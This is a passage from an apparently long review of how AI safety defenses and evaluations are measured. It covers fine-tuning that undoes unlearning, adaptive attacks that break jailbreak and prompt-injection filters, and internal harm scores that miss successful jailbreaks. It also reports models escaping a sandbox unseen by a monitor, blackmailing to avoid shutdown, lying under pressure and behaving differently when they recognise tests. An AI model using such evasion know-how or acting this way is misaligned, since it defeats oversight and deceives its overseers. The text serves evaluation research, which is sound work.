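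The result for unlearning is stronger. Che and colleagues raised accuracy by more than 30 points within 16 fine-tuning steps, on at most 128 examples, for every method that had preserved the model's general ability. A single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. These methods probably never removed the knowledge, since it came back so quickly.

### Durability claims that didn't hold up

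Qi and colleagues call a safeguard durable if changing the weights can't remove it, or if removing it that way is much harder. They re-examined TAR and RepNoise, two defenses whose original papers claimed durability, mostly within the limits those papers had set. Small changes to the tests overturned the claims.

The TAR paper had reported that two fine-tuning attacks failed completely on WMDP's biology questions and that a third reached about 45% accuracy. The simplest change Qi and colleagues made was to run each attack five times with different random seeds. The published figures were within the range they observed, but the best run of every attack exceeded 60%, close to the original model's accuracy, so a single run can miss an attack that works.

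Replacing the original papers' training software with a widely used library also made the attacks succeed more consistently. The format of the questions mattered too. An early version of TAR scored about 25% in the standard format, but above 45% when the questions were in the model's normal chat format and a person or GPT-4o picked out the answer from the full reply. The weights were the same in both tests, so the lower score was not a valid measure of unlearning. A later version fixed the problem but reacted too strongly to harmless biology questions.

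The TAR paper also emphasized that it had tested 28 "adversaries" and reported good average results. In the biology tests, 20 of the 28 used the same fine-tuning approach on the same dataset with different settings. An average is useful to a developer who worries about careless users, but an attacker can choose whichever method works. If 27 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and one raises it to 65%, the average is only 26.4%, even though the defense fails against anyone who finds that one attack. The TAR paper itself reported that one of its 28 adversaries had largely broken the defense.

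Qi and colleagues compare a good durability claim to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating means that the safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A claim about a model should similarly name the changes tested and the effort spent on them. A score for one kind of change may not carry over to another. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports results for defenses built to resist fine-tuning. Under other kinds of tampering, attack success rates that were mostly below 10% at first rose to between 16% and 96%.

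### Safety data that looks equally good until the model changes

Developers can also build safety into a model's first stage of training. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) compared versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that differed in their safety data. They counted refusals on 50 harmful prompts before and after removing a refusal direction from the model's activations. This edit leaves the stored weights unchanged but still requires access to them.

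The version trained on filtered text and dangerous passages rewritten as educational ones refused most often before the edit, but lost many of those refusals afterward. Versions also trained on labels marking harmful text, or on example refusals, changed less, and the version trained on all of these changed least. The paper suggests that combining several kinds of data spreads the safety signal across more of the model. It also calls refusal-only training fragile, although none of its six safety-pretraining versions added only refusals.

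The experiment shows which versions keep refusing but not which remain the least harmful, because a model trained only on filtered text may answer badly instead of refusing.

### A filter and a weight edit against the same backdoor

Direct comparisons between a filter and a weight edit are rare. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) includes a small one. Khilar trained models to answer questions about capital cities, with a backdoor that made them agree with the user's wrong suggestion whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The study's main method recovers part of the phrase from the weights. Khilar then used the recovered word to build an input filter, which deleted the word from prompts, and a weight edit, which removed the early layers' response to it.

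| Trigger | ASR with no defense | ASR with weight edit | ASR with input filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Violet ledger" | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| "Tundra beacon" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Each of four others | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mean of all six | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The filter's lower mean comes entirely from one trigger, "Violet ledger". Without it, the edit would average zero and the filter about 0.01. Six triggers in one model with 360 million parameters are too few to establish which defense blocks more attacks. The filter also preserved slightly more accuracy on ordinary questions, 0.88 compared with 0.86. But those questions were about capitals, so they wouldn't reveal the harm that losing the word "ledger" might do to answers about accounting.

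Khilar points out a difference that the ASRs don't show. The edit travels with the weights, while someone has to apply the filter everywhere the model runs. Suppose a share q of the model's use happens without the filter, and the backdoor always works there. The overall rates are then

filter: 0.05 · (1 − q) + 1 · q = 0.05 + 0.95q
edit: 0.10.

The filter has the lower rate only if q is below 0.05/0.95, or about 5%, so the ranking depends on who holds the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers could reasonably choose the filter, but one that gives copies to others should choose the edit.

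The value of a defense built into the weights also depends on what the person holding them wants. Such a defense is much more valuable against hidden backdoors than against deliberate misuse. Someone who downloads a model with a backdoor is a potential victim and has no reason to undo the repair, but a person seeking harmful help has a strong reason to remove an edit that strengthens the model's refusals.

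### Metrics built on the probability of refusing

Internal readings don't change the model. One way to use them is to measure how likely the model is to refuse, which can reveal smaller effects than counting refusals. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, ask a model whether it would refuse a request x or comply, and read off the probability p(x) that it gives to refusing. They then compute

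mean shift = average p(x) with the defense − average p(x) without it,

separately for harmful and harmless requests. A second metric, distance change, measures whether the defense moves the two distributions of p(x) further apart.

In tests, safety reminders and safety training made LLaVA-1.5, a model that accepts images, more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests. Rewriting the request separated harmful requests from harmless ones better. The metrics can therefore show whether a defense helps the model distinguish the two or only makes it refuse more often.

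Long and colleagues leave external filters out of their study, and their metrics couldn't detect one. The probability p(x) depends only on the model and the text it receives, so if an evaluator calculates it for the same requests before and after adding a filter, the mean shift and the distance change are both zero, even if the filter blocks every request.

Averaging only over the requests that pass the filter can even make the filter appear to weaken the defenses. Suppose a model gives p = 0.9 to each of 50 blatantly harmful requests and p = 0.3 to each of 50 subtle ones, for an average of 0.6. A filter that blocks the blatant requests leaves an average of 0.3, a mean shift of −0.3, although no request has become more likely to succeed.

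An evaluator can repair this by counting a block as a refusal. If the filter blocks x with probability b(x), the probability that the whole system refuses is

p_system(x) = b(x) + (1 − b(x)) · p(x).

In the example, the average becomes (50 · 1 + 50 · 0.3)/100 = 0.65, a gain of 0.05. The gain is small because the model would probably have refused most of the blocked requests anyway.

### Internal harmfulness scores and attacks that succeed

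Other readings use the model's internal values to score how harmful a prompt appears. Researchers usually validate them by checking whether harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked whether the scores also identify the attacks that work.

Researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B 100 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside jailbreak prompts. The jailbreaks raised the share of harmful replies from 5% to 27%. They also lowered an internal score's AUROC for separating harmful from harmless prompts from 0.936 to 0.803, so the requests looked less harmful even though they were more likely to get harmful replies. Among the jailbreak prompts, the score's AUROC for separating successes from failures was 0.220. Chance is 0.5, so the score usually ranked successful jailbreaks as less harmful than failed ones. Four other internal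 scores, including one based on the model's tendency to refuse, had AUROCs between 0.145 and 0.248 on the same comparison.

A plausible explanation is that the model refuses when it recognizes harm, so the attacks that succeed are mostly those it doesn't recognize, and these get low scores. Plain requests, with an AUROC of 0.128, also fit this explanation. Luo and colleagues propose a similar explanation as a hypothesis.

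The reversal affects any filter that relies on the score. A filter with a threshold meant to block 5% of harmless prompts blocked 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones. It therefore blocked 35% of all attacks but lowered the ASR by just 4 points. The activation probe in the layered stack discussed earlier similarly caught most plain harmful requests but no optimized attacks.

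The exact AUROC is uncertain because there were only 27 successes and the judges were automated. A second judge counted only 14 successes, but its labels gave the same AUROC. Across the nine combinations of three models' scores with three models' replies, six AUROCs were clearly below chance and none was clearly above it. The AUROCs for Mistral's replies were mostly close to chance.

These scores can still rank prompts by harmful intent, the label used in their training data. The same internal values can also predict whether a jailbreak succeeds if researchers train the score on outcomes instead. That raised the AUROC to 0.930, with 0.875 on kinds of jailbreak left out of training and 0.725 on a separate dataset. This approach requires new labels for each model.

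Even a score for intent needs a careful test. When Luo and colleagues encoded only the harmful prompts, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.89, but it fell to about 0.5 when they encoded the harmless ones too, because the score had been detecting the encoding rather than the intent.

### When behavior returns but the reading stays the same

A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into many features, each of which ideally represents one concept. Some defenses find the features linked to an unwanted behavior and hold them at a fixed value. That value may not be good evidence that the behavior is gone.

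Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, tested this assumption. They left the defense running and searched for small additional changes to the activations that would restore the behavior without moving the controlled features. Geometry leaves plenty of room for such changes. If a feature depends on the activations h through the product a · h, then any change δ with a · δ = 0 has no effect on it:

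a · (h + δ) = a · h.

In a model with 4,096 activation values per token, holding 20 features fixed still leaves at least 4,076 independent directions.

In an unlearning test on WMDP, the search restored 90 of the 91 correct answers that the defense had suppressed, with no measured movement in the controlled features. In a refusal test, the defense made a model refuse 24 harmful prompts that it would otherwise have answered. The search removed the refusal on 23 of them while the features stayed close to their controlled values. But only 15 of the 24 replies resembled the model's original answers, so 23 overstates how much of the behavior came back. The recovery in this test mostly used the part of the activations that the autoencoder can't reconstruct.

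The unlearning result is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks, because the search aimed at the correct answer and may have supplied it, as may have happened in the earlier attempts to restore forgotten image classes. A useful control would test whether the same search can produce a chosen wrong answer just as easily. The method also requires altering activations while the model runs, so it doesn't measure the risk from people who can only send prompts. But it shows that behavior can change while the controlled features stay the same, so those features can't serve as proof that the knowledge was removed.

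Cui and colleagues still consider such features useful for diagnosing a model, locating a behavior and making local edits. The backdoor study shows both the value and the limits of reading a model's internals. Without running the suspect models, Khilar's method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in its main test, so an auditor would know what to investigate. But restoring all the weights that the method reads to their original values still left an ASR of 0.97, so the backdoor worked almost as well as before even though those weights would look untouched.

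## Can one fixed set of attacks test every defense?

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the attacks as well as the defense. Running the same hundred attack prompts against a filter and a retrained model can be an unfair comparison, because the prompts may exploit a weakness that only one of the two has. A fixed set of attacks, like a judge, can therefore measure one kind of intervention more accurately than another.

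Researchers who study image classifiers ran into this problem years earlier. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly however an attacker alters them, within a set limit. For a classifier f and n images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ,

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every allowed change δ],

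where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Nobody can try every change to an image, so evaluators run an attack and count the images on which it fails. As Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of classifiers, this gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If an attack fails on 60 of 100 images, robust accuracy is at most 60%, and a better attack might lower that bound to zero.

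### Hidden gradients

The standard attacks follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error fastest. A defense can stop these attacks by making the gradient useless, even if just as many images still fool the classifier.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defense can keep an attack from getting useful gradients. The defense may include a step, such as rounding, that has no usable gradient. It may add randomness, which makes the gradient from one run unreliable for attacking the next. Or it may run such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous.

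"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" retested nine defenses from ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. Attacks designed to get around this defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. The claims for the other two, which both trained the classifier on adversarial examples, held up.

One of the seven defenses encoded each pixel as a series of on-off steps. Combined with adversarial training, it had a robust accuracy of 80% in its creators' test, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. The new attack reduced the 80% to 30%, which is 17 points lower than adversarial training alone.

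Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of hidden gradients. For example, random guessing may find errors that the gradient attack missed, or an attacker who can't see inside the model may do better than one who can. Other researchers came to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defense was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't cover every case.

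By 2020, researchers were testing most new defenses with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) retested thirteen of these defenses and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. One defense's accuracy fell from a claimed 50% to 0.16%, while another's fell only from 55% to 37%. Many of the original tests had reused an earlier adaptive attack without adjusting it for the new defense. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be fully automated.

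*RobustBench* uses a fixed set of four attacks, but it restricts which defenses can enter. It excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimization for each input, because no standard test works reliably for them. This makes the ranking more trustworthy, but it can't compare the excluded defenses with the others.

### When a classifier may reject an input

Some classifiers can reject a suspicious image instead of labeling it. Robust accuracy as defined above counts every rejection as an error. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses a definition under which the classifier must label the original image correctly and either reject or correctly label each altered version.

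Suppose a classifier labels 100 images correctly when there is no attack. An attacker can make it mislabel 10 of them, can make it reject another 50 but not mislabel them, and can't affect the remaining 40. The classifier's robust accuracy is 40% by the first definition and 90% by the second. The definitions differ on whether rejecting an attacked image counts as a failure, much like the earlier question of whether an agent that stops has defended itself.

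The second definition never counts rejecting an altered image as an error, however small the alteration. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) show in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that this can be misleading. By this definition, one classifier of handwritten digits had a robust accuracy of 75.5% for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. It rejected only 1.8% of unaltered images, but for 99.3% of the test images, some change of 0.02 or less per pixel made it reject them.

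Chen and colleagues therefore count rejection as an error only for small changes. If ε is the largest change allowed and α is between 0 and 1, the classifier must label an image correctly after any change up to αε, and may reject it after larger ones. Setting α = 1 gives the first definition, and α = 0 gives the second. They recommend plotting the result for many values of α, because the right cutoff depends on how much harm a rejection does.

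| Classifier of handwritten digits | Errors, α = 0 | Errors, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier described above (CCAT) | 24.5% | 99.4% |
| Chen and colleagues' method (CPR) | 9.6% | 9.7% |

A fixed set of attacks can also make a detector look better than it is. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple detectors catch nearly every image altered by *RobustBench*'s standard attacks, and argues that such attacks would rarely succeed in practice. But those attacks aren't designed to avoid detection. One of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues retested had a reported detection rate of 71% on adversarial images. The standard attacks tend to produce images on which the classifier is either unusually confident or unusually close to switching labels, and the detector relied on these traits. An attack that avoided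 these traits fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught none of the images.

### An exchange rate between detectors and classifiers

Tramèr proved that if a detector is robust by the second definition against changes up to a distance ε, one can construct an ordinary classifier, one that never rejects an input, that is at least as robust against changes up to ε/2.

The construction uses the detector as a component. Suppose an attacker moves an image x to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If the detector rejects x̂, the new classifier searches within ε/2 of x̂ for an input that the detector accepts, and uses its label. The search can't come up empty, because the original image is in range and the detector accepts it. Any input x′ that it finds satisfies

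d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

and the detector labels every input it accepts within that distance correctly.

The theorem requires the distance d to be a true metric, because the argument above uses the triangle inequality. This rules out, for example, measuring an attack by the size of a patch stuck onto the image. The search is also far too slow to run on a real neural network, so the theorem doesn't provide a usable classifier. A similar construction turns a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε, although that detector may reject many unaltered images.

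The theorem can still be used to check whether a detector's score is plausible. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One claimed 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Either the detector was an unrecognized breakthrough, or the attacks used to test it were too weak. Tramèr considers weak attacks more likely, since most of the tests used attacks that weren't adapted to the detector.

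This is a rare case in which theory shows how to compare scores across two kinds of intervention, and it has no obvious counterpart for jailbreaks. *Position* points out that attackers can send a language model any text they like, so researchers have no agreed limit like the one on changes to an image.

### Twelve defenses for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that tests of language-model defenses had fallen behind the standards for image classifiers. Researchers usually tested a defense on a fixed set of known attack prompts, or ran a general-purpose attack without adapting it to the defense. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to retest twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against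 most of the defenses.

The failures covered several kinds of intervention:

| Defense | Kind | ASR with adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks in the prompt | above 95% |
| Circuit Breakers | training | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | training | 96% |
| PromptGuard | filter | above 90% |
| PIGuard | filter | 71% |
| MELON | hidden second run of the model | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

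On a standard set of fixed attacks, the attack success rate was as low as 1% for Spotlighting and 2% for MetaSecAlign. Such a set especially overstates the strength of defenses trained on similar examples. A filter trained on published attack prompts may recognize the published prompts in a test but few others.

People did even better than the automated attacks. In a competition with more than 500 participants, they found successful attacks in every scenario. On a subset of scenarios and defenses, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. The comparison is unequal because it measures one program against the combined ideas of many people.

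Fixed attacks are still useful for testing a defense against unsophisticated attackers. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters can block such attackers, and many real attackers may only copy prompts they find online. A low attack success rate on known prompts is good evidence that a defense will stop these people, but little evidence that it will stop someone who studies the defense.

### The cost of a different attack for each defense

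The table can't be used to rank the six defenses. For each defense, Nasr and colleagues chose an attack they thought likely to work. They mostly followed the original papers' tests, so the tasks and definitions of success differ too. They warn that their figures are "not necessarily comparable across defenses". PIGuard's 71% could mean it is harder to defeat than MetaSecAlign, or that the researchers found a less suitable attack for it. MELON's two figures differ by 19 points only because of what the attacker knew.

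Let w be the ASR that the best possible attacker would achieve, and g the amount by which an actual search falls short of it. With a perfect judge, the measured rate is w − g, so for two defenses A and B

measured difference = (w_A − w_B) − (g_A − g_B).

Adaptive attacks narrow the gap between the measured success rate and the best attacker's success rate for both defenses, but nothing makes the two gaps equal. Suppose the best attacker would succeed 90% of the time against defense A and 70% against defense B. If a team finds attacks that succeed 40% of the time against A and 65% against B, A will look 25 points safer when it is actually 20 points less safe. This could easily happen if A is complicated or the team has more experience with defenses like B.

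An adaptive attack can therefore disprove a claim of robustness without showing which of two defenses is better. For image classifiers, a mathematical guarantee can sometimes show this. One classifier in Tramèr's study has a proven robust accuracy of 39% against image changes of a certain size. If an attack of that size reduces another classifier's accuracy to 30% on the same images, that other classifier is definitely less robust. According to *Position*, existing defenses for language models offer no comparable guarantees.

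### Equal budgets

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives attacks of the same type an equal number of queries to the model, selects representative attacks, and runs them against each defense with the same budgets. It also limits every attacker to writing a single prompt.

An equal query budget removes the most obvious unfairness, such as comparing one attempt with 392. But the same number of queries can take different amounts of effort, and researchers have proposed other measures, such as the amount of computation. These budgets don't include the weeks an expert may spend understanding a defense. Testers can also use an equal budget on an attack that suits one defense and not the other, which brings back the problem of fixed attacks.

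Athalye and colleagues object to any limit on an attacker's computing power. They argue that a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues also ask only whether a defense can be broken, not how much work it takes. But the number of queries an attacker needs matters a lot to a developer who can ban suspicious accounts. Limiting queries or computing power in an evaluation is appropriate when the threat model includes a real limit on the attacker, but arbitrary when the evaluator does it only for convenience.

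### The strongest result from a shared pool

Evaluators can also run a varied pool of attacks against every defense and count a goal as achieved if any of them succeeds. Athalye and colleagues recommend choosing the best attack separately for each image. If s(a, i) is 1 when attack a succeeds on case i, the score is

(1/n) Σᵢ maxₐ s(a, i), rather than maxₐ (1/n) Σᵢ s(a, i).

If one attack succeeds on the first 50 of 100 cases and another on the last 50, the first formula gives 100% and the second gives 50%. For language models, a larger pool of attacks inflates the ASR because the judge has more chances to count a failed attack as a success, as it does with repeated attempts.

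The pool of attacks can grow over time. *RobustBench* lists the result of its standard attacks next to the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found. For the top three classifiers in an early version, these differed by at most 0.06 percentage points. Another model, whose creators had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, scored 18.5% under the standard attacks and 7.4% when one of them was repeated with more random starting points. A warning now appears when the results suggest that the accuracy measured by the standard attacks may be too high.

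A shared pool of attacks is fair only if it contains good attacks on every kind of defense being compared. The lowest known figure for a defense also depends on how many people have tried to break it, so a new or obscure defense has an advantage over a famous one.

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) tests every defense with the same search procedure instead of the same attacks. A program combines known techniques into an attack for each defense. It rediscovered or improved on some attacks that experts had designed by hand. But it can only combine techniques that someone has given it, so testing a new kind of defense may still need a human expert.

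### Reporting and testing the search

Evaluators can report how hard they searched, whatever method they use. Tramèr and colleagues describe their failed attempts as well as their final attacks, so readers can judge whether a defense resisted a serious effort. They also test whether more effort would change the result. For the defense whose accuracy fell only to 37%, doubling the number of steps and using ten random starting points lowered accuracy by one more percentage point. This suggests that the attack was already close to its limit, though a different attack might lower accuracy further.

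*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a direct test of the attack. Researchers plant a weakness in a copy of the defense, keep the copy otherwise as similar as possible to the original, and run the same attack on it. If the attack misses the planted weakness, its failure against the original defense is poor evidence of robustness.

The method comes from image classification, but evaluators could adapt it to compare interventions in language models. They could plant ten weaknesses in copies of a filter and ten in copies of a model with edited weights. If the search found nine in the filter and two in the model, a lower ASR for the edited model would be very weak evidence that it was safer. Making the planted weaknesses equally hard to find would be difficult, because a gap in a filter's coverage and a flaw in a model's weights can't be measured on the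 same scale.

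## What do honesty and misconduct tests measure after training aimed at them?

Developers also test how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it, including whether it lies or secretly works against its instructions. Training can improve scores on these tests without making the model more honest or better behaved in general. The model may answer less often, or learn to behave well only in situations that resemble the test.

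### Declining to answer and the honesty score

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's own belief, made so that someone will accept it as true. A model is therefore inaccurate but honest if it repeats a mistake that it believes to be true.

The benchmark has 1,500 examples. Each one pressures the model to state something false, for instance by asking it to continue a draft that contains false claims. To find out what the model believes, the researchers usually ask about the same fact three times without the pressure, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. They count consistent answers as a belief. A language model acting as judge identifies the position each reply takes, and a program compares the positions.

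Let H be the share of examples in which the model is honest, L the share in which it lies, and E the share in which it evades the question or has no consistent belief. The three add up to 1, and the honesty score is

1 − L = H + E.

Evading therefore earns as much credit as telling the truth. In this invented example, training makes a model evade half of the questions it used to answer, whether honestly or not:

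| Model | Honest (H) | Lies (L) | Neither (E) | Honesty score | H / (H + L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 40% | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| After training | 20% | 20% | 60% | 80% | 50% |

The lying rate halves and the honesty score rises by 20 points, but when the model commits to an answer, it is as likely to lie as before.

Real models differ a lot in how often they do neither. The last three columns here follow from the rates that Ren and colleagues report:

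| Model | Honest | Lies | Neither | Honesty score | H / (H + L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.0% | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 51% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B are honest equally often, so the 16-point gap between their scores comes entirely from examples in which they were neither honest nor dishonest. Llama 3.2 1B has the best honesty score of all the models tested but is honest least often. This very small model answered only 23% of the factual questions correctly, so it probably often had no consistent belief to contradict. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power tend to score worse on honesty. The correlation weakened but didn't disappear when they left out examples in which the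 model had no consistent belief.

This matters when the score is used to compare interventions. On Llama 2, Ren and colleagues compared an instruction to be honest with a training method that moves the model's activations towards those produced by honest prompts. The instruction raised the score more on the 7B model (12.2% against 6.6%), and the training raised it more on the 13B model (13.1% against 8.8%). Neither result shows whether the models told the truth more often or just evaded more. A weight edit that left a model unable to answer consistently would also raise the score, and a filter that blocked every pressure prompt would presumably get 100%.

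There is a case for scoring evasion this way. If someone asks for disinformation, declining is probably the best reply, and it isn't a lie. But a user who asks a factual question and gets an evasive answer hasn't been told the truth. Ren and colleagues publish both the honest and lying rates, so readers can apply whichever standard suits their purpose.

Some misconduct tests leave out cases where the model declines. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could escape a weak simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, without alerting a monitor. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives a success rate of 45% for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. That rate covers only the runs in which the model made an attempt, and it refused in 64% of runs. Undetected escapes therefore happened in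 0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 16% of all runs. The 16% better measures how often the whole setup fails, though the 45% is more useful for judging the monitor. Training the model to refuse more could lower the 16% without changing the 45%. It could even raise the 45% if the model mostly gave up attempts that the monitor would have caught.

### Training on cases like the test

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when developers train a model on cases that resemble a misconduct test. It uses "honeypots", fictional situations that give a model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one, the model can avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. The others involve sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

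The researchers first used Claude to write tens of thousands of similar situations and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. This had surprisingly little effect. They then generated new replies with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to weigh ethical obligations openly, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant acted just as acceptably in both sets, but the new replies explained its reasons.

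The researchers also built a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma. The assistant has no goal of its own and only gives advice.

| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Average misconduct on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Test-like cases with acceptable actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like cases with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
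| More test-like cases with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last two models scored almost the same on the honeypots, but the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behavior on a broader automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on test-like cases did not reduce misconduct on such audits. They call this kind of training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer in general.

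Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained on synthetic honeypots, shows a similar pattern. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no honeypot training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why) and on stories about AIs that behave well, which weren't specifically about blackmail or the other honeypots. Training on a large set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% and improved scores on a lighter version of the audit. These experiments started from a different model, so the 19% isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table. But ranking the methods by blackmail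 rate alone would put Sonnet 4.5's honeypot training far ahead of the documents, even though the documents' benefit carried over to other tests.

A misconduct score means little to a reader who doesn't know how the developer trained the model. Good behavior in three honeypots is some evidence of good behavior under other temptations if the training had nothing to do with honeypots, but if the model was trained on thousands of them, that behavior may show only that the training worked. Knowing only the last stage of training may not be enough. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on the documents they were trained on earlier.

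The evidence for the advice data has limits too. Kutasov and colleagues compared many versions of their datasets by honeypot score. When they left out the step in which Claude rewrites each reply to fit the constitution, misconduct rose to 19%. Because the honeypots helped to show which recipe worked, they are no longer a fully independent test of it, and the audit result deserves more weight. Anthropic also ran the study on its own models with its own audit, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why the methods work.

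Training on ethical dilemmas may also have taught the model to recognize an ethics test. Both models in these experiments finished their initial training before Anthropic published the honeypots, so they couldn't have read about the honeypots during that training. They could still have learned what such tests tend to look like.

### When the model recognizes the test

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently from how it behaves in ordinary use. Suppose it recognizes a share a of test runs, misbehaves at a rate m₁ in those runs, and misbehaves at a rate m₀ in the others. The measured rate is then

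M = a · m₁ + (1 − a) · m₀.

If the model rarely thinks it is being tested in ordinary use, m₀ is the rate that matters there. Training can lower M by reducing m₀, but also by reducing m₁ or by making the model recognize more tests. In this invented example, two kinds of training have nearly the same effect on the measured rate:

| Model | Tests recognized (a) | Misconduct if recognized (m₁) | Misconduct if not (m₀) | Measured rate (M) |
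|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 20% | 14.6% |
| After training A | 90% | 2% | 20% | 3.8% |
| After training B | 30% | 2% | 4% | 3.4% |

In ordinary use, the model would still misbehave 20% of the time after training A, compared with 4% after training B.

In 2025, Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research (an organization that tests models for deception), trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. They then counted covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting important information. In tests that differed from the training cases, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites the key experiment, in which covert actions became less common when such remarks were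 added and more common when they were removed. Schoen and colleagues therefore could not rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of the improvement.

The formula shows how much awareness it would take to explain all of it. Suppose the training didn't change m₀, and the model misbehaves no more often when it recognizes a test than when it doesn't. Then m₀ is at least 13%, the overall rate before training. After training, the unrecognized runs alone contribute (1 − a) · m₀ to the measured rate, so

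(1 − a) · 13% ≤ 0.4%, which gives a ≥ 97%.

Unless the model recognized nearly every test, the training must have reduced misconduct in unrecognized runs as well. (This treats all the tests as equally tempting. If the model mostly failed to recognize the mild ones, a could be lower.)

It now seems plausible that models often recognize when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on tests of unreleased models. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This figure doesn't show how often the model believed it was being evaluated, or whether considering the possibility changed its behavior.

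Anthropic's own figure for the same model comes closer to measuring influence. Its investigators examine the model's internal activity for signs that it treated a situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. They found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this figure doesn't show whether awareness made the behavior better or worse, or by how much. An effect on 43% of transcripts could mean that the audit misses a lot of misconduct, or that the model made many small choices differently.

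### Awareness need not explain the improvement

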